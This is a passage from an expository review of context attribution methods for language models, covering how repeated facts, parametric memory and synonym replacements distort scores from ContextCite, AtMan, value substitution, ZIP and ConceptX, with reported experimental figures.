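When a document states a fact four times, as with the 92% figure, each statement gets an eighth of the weight that a single statement would get. ContextCite's LASSO regression may reduce such small weights to zero. The Shapley values always sum to 1 here, but each statement still ranks lower the more often the document repeats the fact.

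Yuan and colleagues found such a split when they ran ContextCite with Qwen3-4B, using 128 random subsets of the text blocks on the six pages. The gold block scored an average of 32.8 on controls and 10.1 with copies, while all the instances of a copied fact together scored 30.6. The highest-ranked gold block had an average rank of 2.7 on controls and 13.0 with copies, so a reader who looks only at the top five blocks could easily miss a fact that the answer depends on. Individual rankings were unstable (the correlation between those from 64 and 128 subsets was only 0.46), so the averages are more informative than any single explanation.

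*MaxShapley* (2025) proposes a way to share credit among the sources behind an AI-written search answer. It deliberately gives more credit to the more relevant of two overlapping sources instead of splitting it equally. A language model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. A point's value is the highest score among the available sources. If two sources support a point with scores of 0.8 and 0.4, their Shapley values are 0.6 and 0.2. This may be a sensible way to pay publishers, but the scores are judgments of support, so they belong to corroborative attribution, and the model that wrote the answer may have relied on the weaker source.

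### Masking the copies together

Masking every copy of a fact requires finding the copies first. An early attempt is AtMan (Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues, 2023), a method for models that read text and images. AtMan reduces the model's attention to a token, rather than deleting it, by multiplying the token's attention scores by 0.1 in every layer. It then measures how much less likely the original output becomes. Deiseroth and colleagues noted that suppressing one token at a time often fails when the input is redundant. For example, a panda in a photograph covers many of the patches into which the model divides the image, so the model can still recognise it with one patch suppressed.

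AtMan addresses this by suppressing similar tokens together. It computes the cosine similarity s between the chosen token's vector and every other token's vector. Wherever s is at least 0.7, it multiplies the other token's attention scores by 1 − 0.9s, so it suppresses the most similar tokens the most. On a large set of labelled photographs, this located the objects clearly better than suppressing single tokens.

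There is much less evidence for text. Deiseroth and colleagues chose the 0.7 threshold using images and show the benefit of grouping only for images. AtMan as a whole did slightly better than the best gradient-based method they tried at locating answers in short passages (73.7 against 72.7 on a precision measure). Lan, Xu and colleagues later tested it on another model in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) and found that it did considerably worse than AttnLRP, a newer gradient-based method (0.315 against 0.565 on a measure where random scores got 0.113). Neither group examined repeated facts in these comparisons.

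AtMan's grouping may also work poorly on text, because AtMan computes similarity from the model's first layer, where a text model normally gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs. Grouping would therefore link the "92" on page 7 to the "92" on page 34, but also to any unrelated "92", and it could miss the same fact stated in different words.

Yuan and colleagues' method addresses this by checking the meaning of each match. A model that reads images (Qwen2.5-VL) writes down the fact that the region under test provides, along with its key words or numbers. A search then collects text blocks elsewhere in the document that contain one of those words or numbers or otherwise resemble the fact. The same model checks whether each block, by itself, states the same fact with the same value. The method then masks all the accepted blocks along with the original region. The table shows the percentage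 of correct answers that survived. Yuan and colleagues masked whole blocks of text here instead of single lines, so survival with every annotated instance masked is lower than in the earlier table for both image models. It is unchanged for the text model.

| Model | Gold region only | Automatically found set | Every block with a key word or number | Every annotated instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
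| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 37.9 | 20.7 | 24.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9 | 34.6 | 19.2 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-4B (text) | 76.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

For Qwen2.5-VL, masking the automatic set lowered survival by 48.3 points, which is 78% of the 62.1-point drop from masking every annotated instance. The share was almost the same for the other two models, although with so few items the intervals start at about 50%. Masking the same amount of unrelated text along with the gold region made little difference.

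Skipping the check and masking every block with a matching word or number lowered survival even further, but it also masked three times the area. Only 27% of the additional blocks were copies, compared with 61% with the check. It changed whether the answer was correct on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3% with the check. When survival falls below the level for the annotated set, as it did for Qwen3-4B, the mask has probably removed other things the model needed.

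The automatic method found only about half of the pages with copies, short of Yuan and colleagues' 70% target. It did well in the masking experiment partly because only copies within the six pages mattered, and it found at least one for 21 of Qwen2.5-VL's 29 items. In a prompt containing the whole document, a single missed copy could preserve the answer. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence that the model didn't rely on the masked content than a changed answer is that it did.

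### Which copy the model read

Finding every copy of the fact would still not show which one the model used. In a simplified version of the survey report, the fact appears in one chart and one sentence. One hypothetical model reads the chart and uses the sentence only if the chart is missing, another does the reverse, and a third always combines the two.

| Visible to the model | Prefers the chart | Prefers the sentence | Combines both |
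|---|---|---|---|
| Chart and sentence | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Sentence only | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Chart only | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Neither | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The three columns are identical, so no calculation based on these outputs can distinguish the models, whether it uses leave-one-out scores, a surrogate or Shapley values. Yuan and colleagues' results show the same pattern for Qwen3-4B, where 76% of answers survived when they masked either the gold or the copies alone, and 20% survived when they masked both.

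*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies an example of this problem from philosophy to neural networks. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and each was enough to break the bottle, this is called overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, this is called preemption. In both cases the bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so removing either throw alone does not distinguish the two cases.

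Changes in an answer's probability don't reliably show which copy of a fact the model used. Mueller points out that several causes inside a neural network usually add to one another, so removing one has at least a small effect. But the drop in probability after masking one copy measures how well the model can answer from the other. If masking the chart lowers the probability of "92%" more than masking the sentence does, that may only mean the sentence is harder to use alone, not that the model read the chart. *Cited but Unused* (2026) likewise attributes the weak results of deletion tests to redundancy, which keeps the drop small whichever source the model used.

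Finding out which copy the model read requires examining its internal computation. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) includes a small experiment of this kind, with seven facts such as "My dog's name is Pepper". The experimenters ran the model on a version with a different name, "Rocky", and transferred its internal state at one position into the run on the original. Transferring the state at the name's position switched the model's preference completely from one name to the other, except in the late layers, while transferring it at the subject's position had no effect. Preventing the answer from attending to the name removed 59% of the benefit of including the fact in the prompt. Each prompt stated its fact only once, so the experiment shows where the model read the name but not which of two copies it would use.

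## A fact the model already knows

Sometimes the other copy of a fact is in the model's trained weights. A model can output many facts it learned in training, such as the capital of France, without reading them in the prompt. Researchers call this stored knowledge parametric memory. Masking a passage doesn't remove it, so a passage can contain the answer and still score near zero.

An older example shows how easily people misread such scores. Aleph Alpha explains its models' answers with AtMan, the method by Deiseroth and colleagues that turns down the model's attention to one part of the prompt at a time. The *Explainability* page of its developer documentation uses a prompt with an instruction to answer from the context and one sentence of context, about Romulus and Remus founding Rome on April 21, 753 BC. The page lists the scores for two questions.

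| Part of the prompt | "In which country is Rome located?" (answer: Italy) | "In which month was Rome founded?" (answer: April) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use the context | 0.216 | 0.276 |
| Sentence about the founding of Rome | −0.181 | 0.85 |
| The question | 3.710 | 2.205 |
| "A:" | 0.110 | 0.776 |

Aleph Alpha took the −0.181 as a sign that "Italy" was a hallucination and the 0.85 as a sign that "April" was not. But "Italy" is the right answer, since Rome is in Italy. The low score is also correct, because the sentence doesn't mention Italy and the answer must have come from the model's memory. Aleph Alpha's mistake was to infer that an answer is hallucinated, which it defines as made-up, irrelevant or incorrect, because it didn't come from the context. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, separate two kinds of hallucination: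 misusing the context and stating something false from memory. "Italy" is at most the first kind, since the prompt asked for an answer from the context. A later version of Aleph Alpha's *Explainability*, online in January 2026, has the same example and conclusion.

The evidence about "April" is also weaker than it looks. The sentence scored only slightly higher than "A:", which contains no information about Rome, and the model may well have known the traditional founding date.

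The harder case is a passage that states the known fact. Suppose the context also said "Rome is the capital of Italy", and that deleting this sentence lowered the probability of "Italy" from 0.99 to 0.97. Its leave-one-out score would be 0.02, compared with 3.81 for the sentence about Mara and Lisbon. The score would be the same whether the model used the sentence or ignored it. An experimenter can mask every copy of a fact in a document, but can't mask a fact stored in the weights by editing the prompt.

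Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem with facts the model has already written. If a response reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the second sentence may get no sources, because the model can work out the age from the first.

### Changing the value instead of hiding it

Abbas, Zia and Windridge, in *Cited but Unused*, replace a fact with a false one instead of deleting it. They study systems that retrieve passages for a question, put them in the prompt and have the model cite them by number. Their procedure, counterfactual value substitution, has five steps:

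1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages.
2. A program looks for a number, typically a year, that occurs in both the answer and the passages. It skips the case if the question contains the number too, since the model could then read it there.
3. The program puts a false number in its place in every passage and every passage title. By default, a year moves by 18 to 40 years.
4. The model answers the same question from the edited passages.
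5. If the new answer gives the false number, the claim counts as coming from the passages. If it gives the original number, the claim counts as coming from memory. Answers with neither number get no label.

When asked what year the first iPhone was made, Qwen2.5-7B followed the edited passages and answered 1967. But in response to a question about a character in *Smokey and the Bandit*, it dated the film to 1977 and cited three passages for its answer, even though the edited passages gave the date as 1952.

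The table gives the results for ASQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% |

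Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, though only the differences between the two smallest models and the largest are clear. Llama-3.1-8B answered from memory almost twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size. All these models are small by current standards, and the test covers only claims that contain a number.

### How far the number moves

The rates depend on how wrong the false number is. Abbas and colleagues varied the distance for two models.

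| Change in the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Three hypothetical models show why. All three know that *Smokey and the Bandit* came out in 1977, and the entries are the years they would give.

| Year in the passages | Follows the passages | Answers from memory | Follows the passages unless the year seems wrong |
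|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1977 | 1977 | 1977 |
| No passages | 1977 | 1977 | 1977 |
| 1980 | 1980 | 1977 | 1980 |
| 1952 | 1952 | 1977 | 1977 |

Masking compares the first two rows, where the models' results are identical. Substituting 1980 singles out the model that answers from memory. Substituting 1952 groups the cautious model with it, even though the cautious model normally takes the year from the passages. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their procedure really measures resistance to contradicting evidence. They consider the smallest change the best indicator of where the answer came from, so 4.6% and 8.5% are the better estimates for these two models.

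Even a small change to the prompt can mislead. A model might answer from memory when the passages agree with what it remembers, but follow the passages when they don't. It would then count as reading the passages, even though its original answer came from memory. That label describes the model's behaviour with the edited prompt, and applying it to the original answer assumes that the model worked the same way both times.

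*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when a prompt makes a model's trained answer compete with the context, models follow the context less often for facts they know better. A Llama model followed the context 85% of the time for the least certain facts and 54% of the time for the most certain. So a model could read two passages in the same way and still get different labels for them because one fact was more familiar.

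### A year left in the title

The first version of the experiment produced rates about twice as high because the program edited the text of the passages but mistakenly left their titles unchanged. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had 2029 in every sentence, a model that took 2016 from the title would count as answering from memory.

Abbas and colleagues discovered this when people labelled the answers without seeing the automatic labels. These people disagreed with the program on 18 of 97 cases, 15 of them for this reason. The true number was still visible in a title or in the question in 31% to 95% of the cases labelled as memory, depending on the model and dataset. Correcting the procedure lowered the rate from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. On QAMPARI, a set of questions with many answers each, it fell from 16.2% to 2.4% (3 of 124 claims).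 Before the correction, all the rates were between 12% and 22%, and Abbas and colleagues had taken this consistency for a real finding.

A title is another copy of the fact. Failing to mask a copy distorted the result, as it did in the masking experiments on documents, but here it made the model seem to rely on memory when it was reading the title.

The corrected labels are still imperfect. Three annotators judged 120 answers by Qwen2.5-14B, and their majority judgment matched the program's label on 83% of the answers that had one. Most disagreements involved answers that gave the false number but questioned it. For example, when asked for the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, the model answered 2029, the year given in the edited passages, but added that the date seemed unusually high and could be an error. Qwen2.5-14B did this in 140 cases, a quarter of its records, while the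 other models almost never did. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as coming from the passages, and without them the model's rate would be 20.0% instead of 13.3%. Either choice is defensible, since these answers repeat the passages but also reflect the model's conflicting memory.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) found a higher figure for a related problem. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, they report that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the document it cited. Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. They copied four words of the model's answer into a passage it hadn't cited and asked again. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added the four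 words to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

About one citation in seven moved in this way on two sets of Wikipedia questions, and about one in 35 did on a set of web questions. No citations moved without the added words, so the words caused the change. But this experiment tests how a model chooses its citations. Heath Ledger's name could have come from the article or from memory in both runs, so these rates don't conflict with those from value substitution.

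### Can deletion scores detect memory?

Abbas and colleagues used these labels to check whether existing scores distinguish claims based on memory from claims based on the passages. They report the AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen memory claim above a randomly chosen passage claim. Guessing gives 0.5. For leave-one-out, a small drop in probability should indicate that a claim came from memory.

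| Score | Mean AUROC | Range over six models |
|---|---|---|
| Change at the disputed number when all passages are removed | 0.79 | 0.70–0.88 |
| Change over the whole sentence when all passages are removed (ConSens) | 0.70 | 0.62–0.75 |
| Leave-one-out, one passage removed at a time | 0.61 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Whether a passage supports the claim | 0.51 | 0.45–0.55 |

ContextCite was run only on Qwen2.5-7B, with 64 random masks per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507, with an interval from 0.413 to 0.605, so it did no better than guessing. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims.

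The best score compares the model's uncertainty when it writes the year, once with the passages in the prompt and once without. If the model spreads its probability over many years without the passages and settles on one with them, the year probably came from the passages. If it is already confident without them, the year more likely came from memory. This score significantly outperformed leave-one-out on four of the six models.

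Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results of leave-one-out to both redundancy and the effect of deletion. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible year at once, so it doesn't force the model to choose between years, whereas putting 1952 in the passages does.

This is a good reason to prefer substitution for making the labels, but it doesn't fully explain the table, because the best score also comes from deletion. Two other differences seem to matter more. ConSens removes all the passages, while leave-one-out removes one and leaves others that may contain the same fact. ConSens has a mean AUROC 0.09 higher. Measuring at the number instead of over a whole sentence, where about one token in a dozen carries the disputed fact, adds another 0.09. Abbas and colleagues also tried shifting the passages' support towards a competing value, which should have helped if their explanation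 were complete. This scored 0.656, slightly below the control conditions at 0.663 and 0.672.

Their explanation for the last row of the table has a similar gap. They argue that checking whether a passage supports the claim must fail, because a model that answers from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer. That may be true in ordinary use, but in this experiment the edited passages contradicted every answer from memory. None of Qwen2.5-7B's 35 claims from memory cited a passage containing the claimed year. The checking model should have rejected these citations and didn't, so the result mainly shows that it misses changed numbers.

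### Knowing a fact and using it

Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the best score measures what information the model had, not what it used. They asked Qwen2.5-7B the same questions without any passages and grouped its claims by whether it could still produce the original number.

| Could the model give the number without passages? | Claims | Labelled as memory |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13.2%) |
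| No | 205 | 6 (2.9%) |

Memory claims were more than four times as common among facts the model knew as among facts it didn't, so a score that only detects whether the model knows a fact will do fairly well over all claims. But the model followed the edited passage for 191 of the 220 facts it knew. Separating memory from reading matters most for these 220 claims, and the AUROC on them was 0.651, compared with 0.776 over all claims.

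That is too low for practical use. Across all six models, at most 45% of the claims the score flagged came from memory, whatever the threshold, so most of the warnings would have been false. The score also works less well without a specified number to check. When the detector searched Qwen2.5-7B's whole answer for suspicious numbers, its AUROC dropped from 0.760 to 0.668.

Looking inside the model might help tell whether it recalled an answer or read it in the text. Brink and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' internal states, recorded while the models answered questions about Wikipedia articles. They removed names a model knew from the text, so that it had to recall them, and left in names it didn't know, so that it had to read them. The classifier separated the two cases well, with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.96 (1 is perfect) when it could use all layers.

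When a model both knew the answer and had it in the prompt, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the prompt. Qwen2.5-7B similarly followed the edited passage for 191 of 220 known facts (87%), though the two studies used different questions and measures. Both results suggest that models often read a fact from the prompt even when they could have recalled it. If so, a model will often have used a passage even when the passage's leave-one-out score is near zero.

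The classifier has not been checked on cases where both sources are available, because nobody knows the right label for them. It may also have learned to detect whether the answer appears in the prompt, since in training the answer always appeared in the reading examples and never in the recall examples. When Brink and colleagues put the answer into an unrelated paragraph, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.724. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises the more general concern that a pattern inside a model may predict which source the model will follow, and altering the pattern may even change the answer, although the unaltered model does not use that pattern to choose.

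### Teaching a model the passages

Another way to study the problem is to control what the model knows. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) compare a model before and after further training on a set of cybersecurity texts. Their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, has 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with six passages, three from the texts used in the further training and three from texts left out of it. Without the passages, Llama-3-8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before the further training and 76.6% after, while Qwen3-8B improved from 53.8% to 96.8%.

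The experiment covered ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley. After training, scores shifted lower for the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability. Scores from TokenShapley, which compares internal states instead, changed little. One would expect this pattern if knowledge in the weights makes passages less necessary. However, the experiment had no control model trained on unrelated text, so some of the shift may come from the training itself.

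The order of the passages changed as well. Trinh and colleagues measured agreement between the rankings before and after training with rank-biased overlap, where 1 means identical rankings and the top places count most. The values ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. For comparison, two random orders of six passages share on average d/6 of their top d passages. With the weights used here, that gives

½ × (1 × 1/6 + ½ × 2/6 + ¼ × 3/6 + …) ≈ 0.33

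For AttriBoT and TracLLM on the two 8-billion-parameter models, agreement was 0.34 to 0.36, barely better than chance. A plausible reason is that a model that already knows the answer can give it without any of the passages, so small, mostly accidental differences determine their order.

Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could show which passages the model had been trained on. They treated low-scoring passages as known from training and high-scoring ones as new. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

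This result was close to inevitable because the test includes only questions that the trained model answers correctly without any passages. Removing new passages should therefore make as little difference as removing familiar ones. The test shows that a removal score can't identify training data, but it provides little evidence about whether the score correctly measures a passage's effect on the answer.

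### How many questions are behind the ratios

To judge the rankings by correct answers instead of probabilities, Trinh and colleagues use two ratios, which they compute on the model before the extra training:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

removal impact = (accuracy with all − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all − accuracy with none)

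The first ratio measures whether the top-ranked passages are enough, and the second whether they are needed. Both divide by the gain from having all six passages, so they are unstable if that gain is small. The paper doesn't report the number of questions behind the ratios. On Llama-3-8B, however, all 18 ratios for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM are eighths, rounded to two decimals: 0.25, 0.38, 0.50, 0.63 or 0.75. The simplest explanation is that the six passages produced a net gain of only eight correct answers, though TokenShapley's ratios don't fit this pattern. The ratios for Qwen3-8B are all consistent with a gain of 43.

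If this is right, a single question changes a Llama ratio by 0.125, so TracLLM's removal impact of 0.75 for its top passage would represent six questions, and ContextCite's 0.38 would represent three. These counts would be too small to rank the methods on Llama. They would also mean that the passages barely helped Llama even before the extra training, which would make it a poor model for studying how reliance on passages changes.

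### Should a passage score high if the answer doesn't need it?

Trinh and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "contribute". A passage contributes at the text level if its presence changes the response, and at the knowledge level if it carries knowledge that supports the correct answer. They hold that a good method must give a high score to a passage that contributes at the knowledge level, even when the model has the same knowledge in its weights, and they count a change in ranking after training as a failure.

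In an example from Trinh and colleagues, a passage correctly states that the function df.append() works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model can supply this fact without the passage, the passage scores low, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would discard the evidence a user needs to check the answer. They also mention SelfCite, which trains models to cite sources by rewarding citations whose removal affects the answer. Such a reward could discourage citations for well-known facts.

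Cohen-Wang and colleagues take the text-level view. They acknowledge that a low score for a supporting passage may seem unintuitive to users, but they consider it correct if the model answered from what it already knew, because their method, ContextCite, is meant to find what caused the answer.

The Mara example can test the two positions. Suppose someone trains the model on Mara's biography, so that it now gives "Lisbon" a probability of 0.95 with the first sentence and 0.88 without it. The sentence's score falls from 3.81 to 0.08. The trained model might still take the city from the prompt, and would then answer "Porto" if the sentence said Porto, or it might ignore the sentence and answer "Lisbon" regardless. Under the knowledge-level criterion, the sentence should score high in both cases. A high score would describe the first model better than 0.08 does, but it would be a false explanation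 of the second, because the sentence had no influence on the answer.

So the criterion is too strong for a method meant to explain what a model did. Trinh and colleagues describe a score as a property of the context and the model together. If training changes how a model gets its answer, a faithful score should change too. Their criterion makes more sense for choosing which evidence to keep or show to a reader. But that task is corroborative attribution, and judging whether a passage supports an answer doesn't require masking.

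The text-level view also has a weakness: a low score doesn't show that the model answered from memory. The first version of the trained model uses the sentence, even though the sentence scores 0.08.

Running the model again with all the passages removed shows when this matters. If the model can't give the answer without them, memory is an unlikely reason for a low score, and the passage is probably irrelevant or duplicated elsewhere in the prompt. If it can, the low score doesn't show whether the model read the passage, and slightly changing the fact would be a better test. Abbas and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could give the answer without the passages for 220 of 425 claims. The extra run isn't perfect, since six of the other 205 claims still got the memory label, perhaps because passages on the right topic helped the model recall a number it couldn't produce without them.

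## A synonym where the exact word is required

A word's score depends on what replaces it, as the example with Lisbon and Berlin showed. A synonym keeps the meaning but changes the spelling, so it changes the answer to a question about spelling. If only the meaning matters, the answer stays the same and the word scores zero, however important it is.

### What each replacement tests

Researchers replace words mainly because deleting them often leaves ungrammatical text. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, reduce this problem by deleting words that belong together as a unit, such as "in" and "neck" in "pain in the neck", and by letting users supply alternative wording. Automatic synonyms can also break the grammar. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) uses small edits to find ambiguous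 questions. It takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet, and one of its rules turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?"

Even a grammatical replacement changes more than one thing. Deletion tests whether the word's presence matters. A synonym tests whether its form matters, meaning the exact letters. A neutral or opposite word is meant to test whether the meaning matters, but it changes the form as well. (Words sampled from a fill-in model can be any of these, or the original word again.)

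The table shows the correct answers to two questions about a sofa after each edit. "Sofa" has no opposite, so an unrelated word, "frog", stands in for one.

| In place of "sofa" | "How many letters are in the word sofa?" | "Is a sofa furniture?" |
|---|---|---|
| sofa (original) | 4 | yes |
| nothing (deletion) | unclear | unclear |
| couch (synonym) | 5 | yes |
| item (neutral) | 4 | not necessarily |
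| thing (neutral) | 5 | not necessarily |
| frog (unrelated) | 4 | no |

Replacing "sofa" with "couch" gives "sofa" a high score in the first question and zero in the second. But the first question doesn't depend on what a sofa is, since replacing "sofa" with "frog" leaves the answer at 4. The second question depends entirely on what a sofa is. Synonym replacement can therefore give a word a high score when its meaning is irrelevant and a low score when the word is important.

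Neutral words are no safer as replacements. "Item" and "thing" are about equally vague, but "item" has four letters, like "sofa", while "thing" has five. Deleting "sofa" could also mislead. Asked "How many letters are in the word?", a model might answer 4 because "word" has four letters, and "sofa" would then score zero. Using both "couch" and "frog" as replacements works better, since "couch" keeps the meaning and "frog" keeps the length.

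### "Ascending", "increasing" and "descending"

*Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems* (Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues, 2023) contains a real case like the furniture question. The researchers reworded beginners' programming exercises and had Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, solve them. Replacing "ascending" with "increasing" in two exercises changed the share of correct programs from 70.5% to 73.0%, which was not a significant difference. Nor was there a significant difference for five other synonym swaps, such as "output" for "print".

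Codex was using the word "ascending". When "descending" replaced it in two exercises, 80% and 95% of the programs followed the new instruction. Replacing "ascending" with a synonym had made the word look unimportant because the synonym left the task unchanged.

They also replaced exact strings with long random identifiers in four exercises that specify text the program must print, such as "Hello World". The average share of correct programs fell from 69.0% to 38.8%. The drop shows that Codex had trouble with the unusual strings. In a few programs, it treated them as encoded text and tried to compute them. The drop doesn't show that exact strings matter more than ordinary words, because a program that printed the new identifier counted as correct, although its output had completely changed.

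A model asked to count the letters in a word is right if it answers 4 for "sofa" and 5 for "couch", so a score based on the change in accuracy would be zero. Finding out whether the answer depends on the word requires comparing the new answer with the old one.

Variable names fall between the two cases. Renaming variables to letters such as a, b and c leaves an exercise logically the same, yet it lowered the share of correct programs Codex wrote from 54.6% to 42.0% over ten exercises. Shirafuji and colleagues think Codex relied on conventional names, such as H for height. A name can therefore have a large effect even when the task doesn't require that name. These experiments tested Codex's robustness, not an explanation method.

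### One score from several replacements

*Think or Step-by-Step?* (Gohari Sadr, Madhusudan and Emami, 2025) uses a measure called the ZIP score to test how each word in a short instruction, such as "Let's think step-by-step", affects a model's answers. The method deletes the word or replaces it with synonyms and co-hyponyms (other members of the same category) generated by GPT-4. It then discards edited instructions that are ungrammatical or too far from the original in meaning, which leaves about nine per word. For tasks with a single right answer, a word's ZIP score is the percentage of these edits that change the model's answer, averaged over many problems.

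In their example, the instruction is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" and the question is whether 29 is prime. With "pause" instead of "breath", the model still answers "prime", but with "look" it answers "composite". One of two edits changed the answer, so "breath" scores 50.

Since a word can be deleted in only one way, deletion contributes at most about a ninth of a typical score. The rest comes from replacing the word with synonyms and co-hyponyms, and the averaged score doesn't show which replacements changed the answer. In the letter-counting question, the synonyms "couch" and "settee" and the co-hyponyms "chair" and "bench" all change the answer, so "sofa" scores 100 on these four edits. In "Is a sofa furniture?", "sofa" scores 0 on the same edits because all four replacements are furniture too.

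Gohari Sadr and colleagues checked the method on 20 instructions with a known key word, such as "Say the word green" and "Print the digits 123". Of the studies here, this one comes closest to testing exact words. The table shows how often each method ranked the key word first.

| Model | ZIP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 55% |
| Mixtral | 95% | 80% |
| Llama 2 | 90% | 55% |

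The ZIP figures are slightly inflated because ties for first place count as successes, while LIME's one tie counts as a failure. Without ties, ZIP would score 85% to 90%, still ahead of LIME on every model.

LIME seems to have done worse because it only deletes words. When "Repeat" was deleted from "Repeat the term mirror", GPT-4o mini answered "Reflection", so the verb looked as important as the key word. When "Recite" replaced "Repeat", the model still answered "Mirror", but when "glass" replaced "mirror", it answered "Glass". In this example, synonym replacement correctly showed that the answer depended on the exact word "mirror" but not on the exact word "Repeat".

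However, the model must reproduce the key word exactly in all 20 of the test's instructions. If "round" replaces "circle" in "Display the word circle", the output changes to "round", so even a close synonym reveals that the word matters. The test therefore can't show how ZIP would handle a key word that matters only for its meaning, as in the furniture question.

On ordinary tasks, the scores are harder to interpret. When told to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, GPT-4o mini correctly calculated that a book club would collect $2,412. When "unrelated" replaced "irrelevant" in that instruction, it answered $1,152, overlooking that each member was paying for six hardcovers and six paperbacks. The problem contains no irrelevant information, so the concept of irrelevance had no obvious role in the answer. The model also ran at a setting that allows some random variation, so one changed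 answer may be due to chance.

Gohari Sadr and colleagues guard against this by rerunning the original instruction and keeping only words whose edits change the answers significantly more than reruns do. But they don't subtract the random variation from the scores. On a set of algebra questions, the top three words of this instruction scored 30.7, 30.4 and 30.3. Such similar scores suggest that much of each score reflects how easily the model's answer changes when any word is edited. That could also explain why scores were higher on tasks where the model was less accurate, though this correlation rests on only three sets of questions.

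### ConceptX and its neutral words

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) proposes ConceptX, a method that scores only words with substantial meaning. It first selects content words, such as nouns and verbs, and looks them up in ConceptNet, a large network of linked concepts. It treats words with more links as richer in meaning, but typically keeps all the words it finds. It then masks various combinations of these words by deleting them or by replacing them with either neutral words from GPT-4o mini or opposites from ConceptNet. If a word has no opposite, ConceptX replaces it with a random word.

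ConceptX takes the cosine similarity between each new response and a target, which can be the original response, a reference text or a single word such as "woman". The score of a concept c, before normalization, is

score of c = average similarity when c is kept − average similarity when c is masked

ConceptX scores only content words, so it leaves out some words that can determine an answer. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss "not" and "no". Their list of word types also omits numerals, so ConceptX would probably give no score to "123" in "Print the digits 123".

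The replacement words are meant to be neutral, but about a third of the 35 that Amara and colleagues list are near-synonyms, such as "narrative" for "story", "common" for "usual" and "stay" for "remain", even though the instructions to GPT-4o mini forbid synonyms. In "the part where nothing 's happening", a fragment of a film review, the only listed concept is "happening" and its neutral replacement is "occurring". A low score for "happening" would then mean only that the exact word didn't matter. "Nothing" isn't listed as a concept, although GPT-4o mini itself picked it as the word that makes the fragment negative.

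To compare methods, Amara and colleagues deleted the top-ranked word from film-review sentences and measured the average change in the probability of the original sentiment. A larger change is meant to indicate a better explanation. TokenSHAP, the main competitor, scores every token by deletion.

| Model explained | Random word | TokenSHAP | ConceptX, deletion | ConceptX, neutral | ConceptX, opposite |
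|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.132 | 0.333 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.133 | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.135 | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.133 | 0.348 | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.246 |

TokenSHAP did best on two models and a version of ConceptX on the other two. Amara and colleagues suggest that Gemma and GPT-4o mini rely more on words like "not". Replacing words with neutral ones beat deleting them only on Mistral, and by very little. The comparison comes out the same way on all four models when the test inserts an opposite instead of deleting words, so the result isn't just due to the test using deletion.

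A more basic problem with this test is that a separate sentiment classifier measured the change, not the model being explained. A high value shows that the method found a word with strong sentiment, which may not be the word the model used. Asking GPT-4o mini to name the word gave a change of over 0.4, more than any of the explanation methods did.

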